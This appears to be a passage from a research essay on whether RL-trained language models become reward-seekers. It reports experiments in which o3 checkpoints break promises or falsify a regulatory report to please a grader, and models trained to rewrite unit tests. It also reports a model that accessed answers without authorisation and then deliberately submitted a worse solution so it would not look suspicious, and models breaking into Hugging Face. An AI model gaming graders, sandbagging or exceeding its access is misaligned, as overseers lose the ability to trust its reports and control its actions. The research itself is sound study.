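Switching the model's belief about what the grader rewarded from honesty to finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore had little or no effect on how often it broke its promise, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could succeed by falsifying figures in a report to regulators.

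In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model notes that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It then writes, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasons that the unit tests would fail if it gave up, so it makes the promise and breaks it.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to rewrite the unit tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than how to rewrite them.

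### What the models were following

No model in these experiments ran a test to learn where its reward came from. The researchers supplied that information, and the models acted on it. The experiments therefore omit the first half of Cohen's account, in which the agent investigates the source of its reward, and cover only the second, in which it uses what it has learned.

That half weakens the reply that a trained policy never represents the question. The late checkpoint represented its grader, distinguished what the grader would reward from what its developers wanted, and changed its behavior accordingly. The results are also evidence against the hope that reinforcement learning on useful tasks will by itself produce a goal like the monk's. If the late checkpoint had cared about doing what its developers wanted, it would have kept the promise when it believed they wanted honesty. However,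 these checkpoints had none of the considerable safety training that a released model gets.

Caring what the grader prefers is different from caring about a number in a memory cell. The documents contrasted two judges' tastes, not a grader's real verdict with one the model had forged. A student who writes whatever the examiner likes wouldn't necessarily break into the office to change the marks. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, sometimes prefers the term "grader-sycophancy", because a model may have in mind some imagined form of oversight rather than its training reward in particular. OpenAI describes a similar vagueness in what it calls metagaming, when a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. Such models may use "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. An agent with ideas this vague has no clear value of p to use when calculating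 whether a test is worthwhile.

The method also can't tell whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect something else, such as its present goals. Either way, the model does what it thinks the grader rewards for as long as the grader has power over it. The two motives lead to different behavior when the model can safely seize the reward channel, and none of the o3 tasks gave it that opportunity.

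The effect did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This failure matters because the original finding comes from a single training run of a single family of models. But it is weaker evidence than a clean negative result would be, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the recipe doesn't suit it.

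Evidence from inside other models fits the o3 result better. Højmark and colleagues recount that in 2026 Anthropic used simple probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat differently from tasks that were hard to cheat. The difference grew during training. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

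### Why variety in training might matter

The o3 study measured a rise in reward-seeking but did not explain it. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures, addresses what causes such a rise. Apollo Research developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they checked it on real training runs.

The framework predicts that if the amount of computation stays the same, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is such a strategy. The condition of fixed computation matters because adding tasks then leaves fewer updates for each one. In the made-up figures used earlier, each update strengthens a habit specific to one task by 1 unit and general reasoning about reward by 0.1. If the developer has enough computation for 1000 updates and spreads them over 10 tasks, each habit gains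 100 units and the general reasoning also gains 100. If the same updates are spread over 1000 tasks, each habit gains only 1 unit and the general reasoning still gains 100. The added variety therefore weakens the competing habits and leaves reasoning about reward as strong as before.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied tasks can offset a lower initial rate of reasoning about reward. The boundary between runs that end in reward-seeking and runs that don't is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold cut in that initial rate can be offset by increasing task variety by a roughly constant factor. If real training behaves similarly, a developer who filters discussion of reward out of a model's training data would delay reward-seeking, but a sufficiently broad set of tasks could still produce it.

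The prediction counts against the reply that training never leads an agent to represent the question. The o3 results are compatible with the prediction but don't test it, since the four checkpoints came from one run and nobody varied the range of tasks. The two models differ in too many other respects for a comparison between them to give much evidence that narrower training explains the failure on Olmo. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with equal computation, some on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand, and then measure the gap in each.

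### Looking for the grader

Some models try to find out what the grader wants instead of only guessing. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for a grading script or opened one in up to a third of samples. Assumption 2 would lead us to expect this kind of information-gathering about reward. But reading a script changes nothing, so it doesn't test tampering. It's closer to the query access that lets some agents look up a score in advance.

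GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, came closer to running a tampering test. Højmark and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR found the model packing exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. The model deliberately interfered with the scoring process in a small way to learn what its score depended on, which meets most of the definition of a tampering test. But it sought information about which answers the tests would accept, not about whether its score came from the tests or from some later link in the chain.

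Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed the kind of caution that Cohen expects from a capable agent. It gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that reasons this way weighs the risk of discovery when considering whether to tamper, as the calculation for assumption 4 requires. Low rates of detected tampering are also less reassuring in such an agent than in a simpler model.

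Meinke draws the strongest conclusion from cases like these, that current models are reward-seekers fairly generally. He cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so the models must have arrived at it through a more general pursuit of high reward. If he is right, this would be a serious problem for the idea that models only repeat behavior that training rewarded. But he infers the models' motive from their conduct, and Turner's objection applies here too, because a model determined to finish a task by any means might do the same.

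The technique that changed o3's beliefs could test Turner's and Cohen's claims more directly. One copy of a model would learn that its reward is the number in a log file at the end of an episode. Another would learn that the grader ignores the file and computes the reward elsewhere. Both would then get a task and write access to the file, and would have to choose between finishing the task and forging the number. If only the first copy forged the number, and did so reliably even when that meant abandoning the task, its behaviour would be tracking the reward signal. That would come close to meeting Turner's standard, although researchers would still have to rule out that the training documents had created the desire for reward along with the belief about it.

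To see whether a model would experiment, the researchers would have to leave it unsure whether its grader reads the file. They could teach a third copy that about one grader in ten does, then let it overwrite the number once and see the result before continuing with its remaining tasks. With the payoffs from the opening example, a reward maximiser that assigns a probability of 0.1 to its grader reading the file should run this test if it has at least 14 tasks left and skip it otherwise. A model that tested with fifty tasks left but not with five would be weighing the value of information about its reward, as Cohen says an advanced agent would. One that tested equally often in both cases might only be curious. If a model never tested, the researchers would need another experiment to find out whether it had declined or hadn't thought of it.
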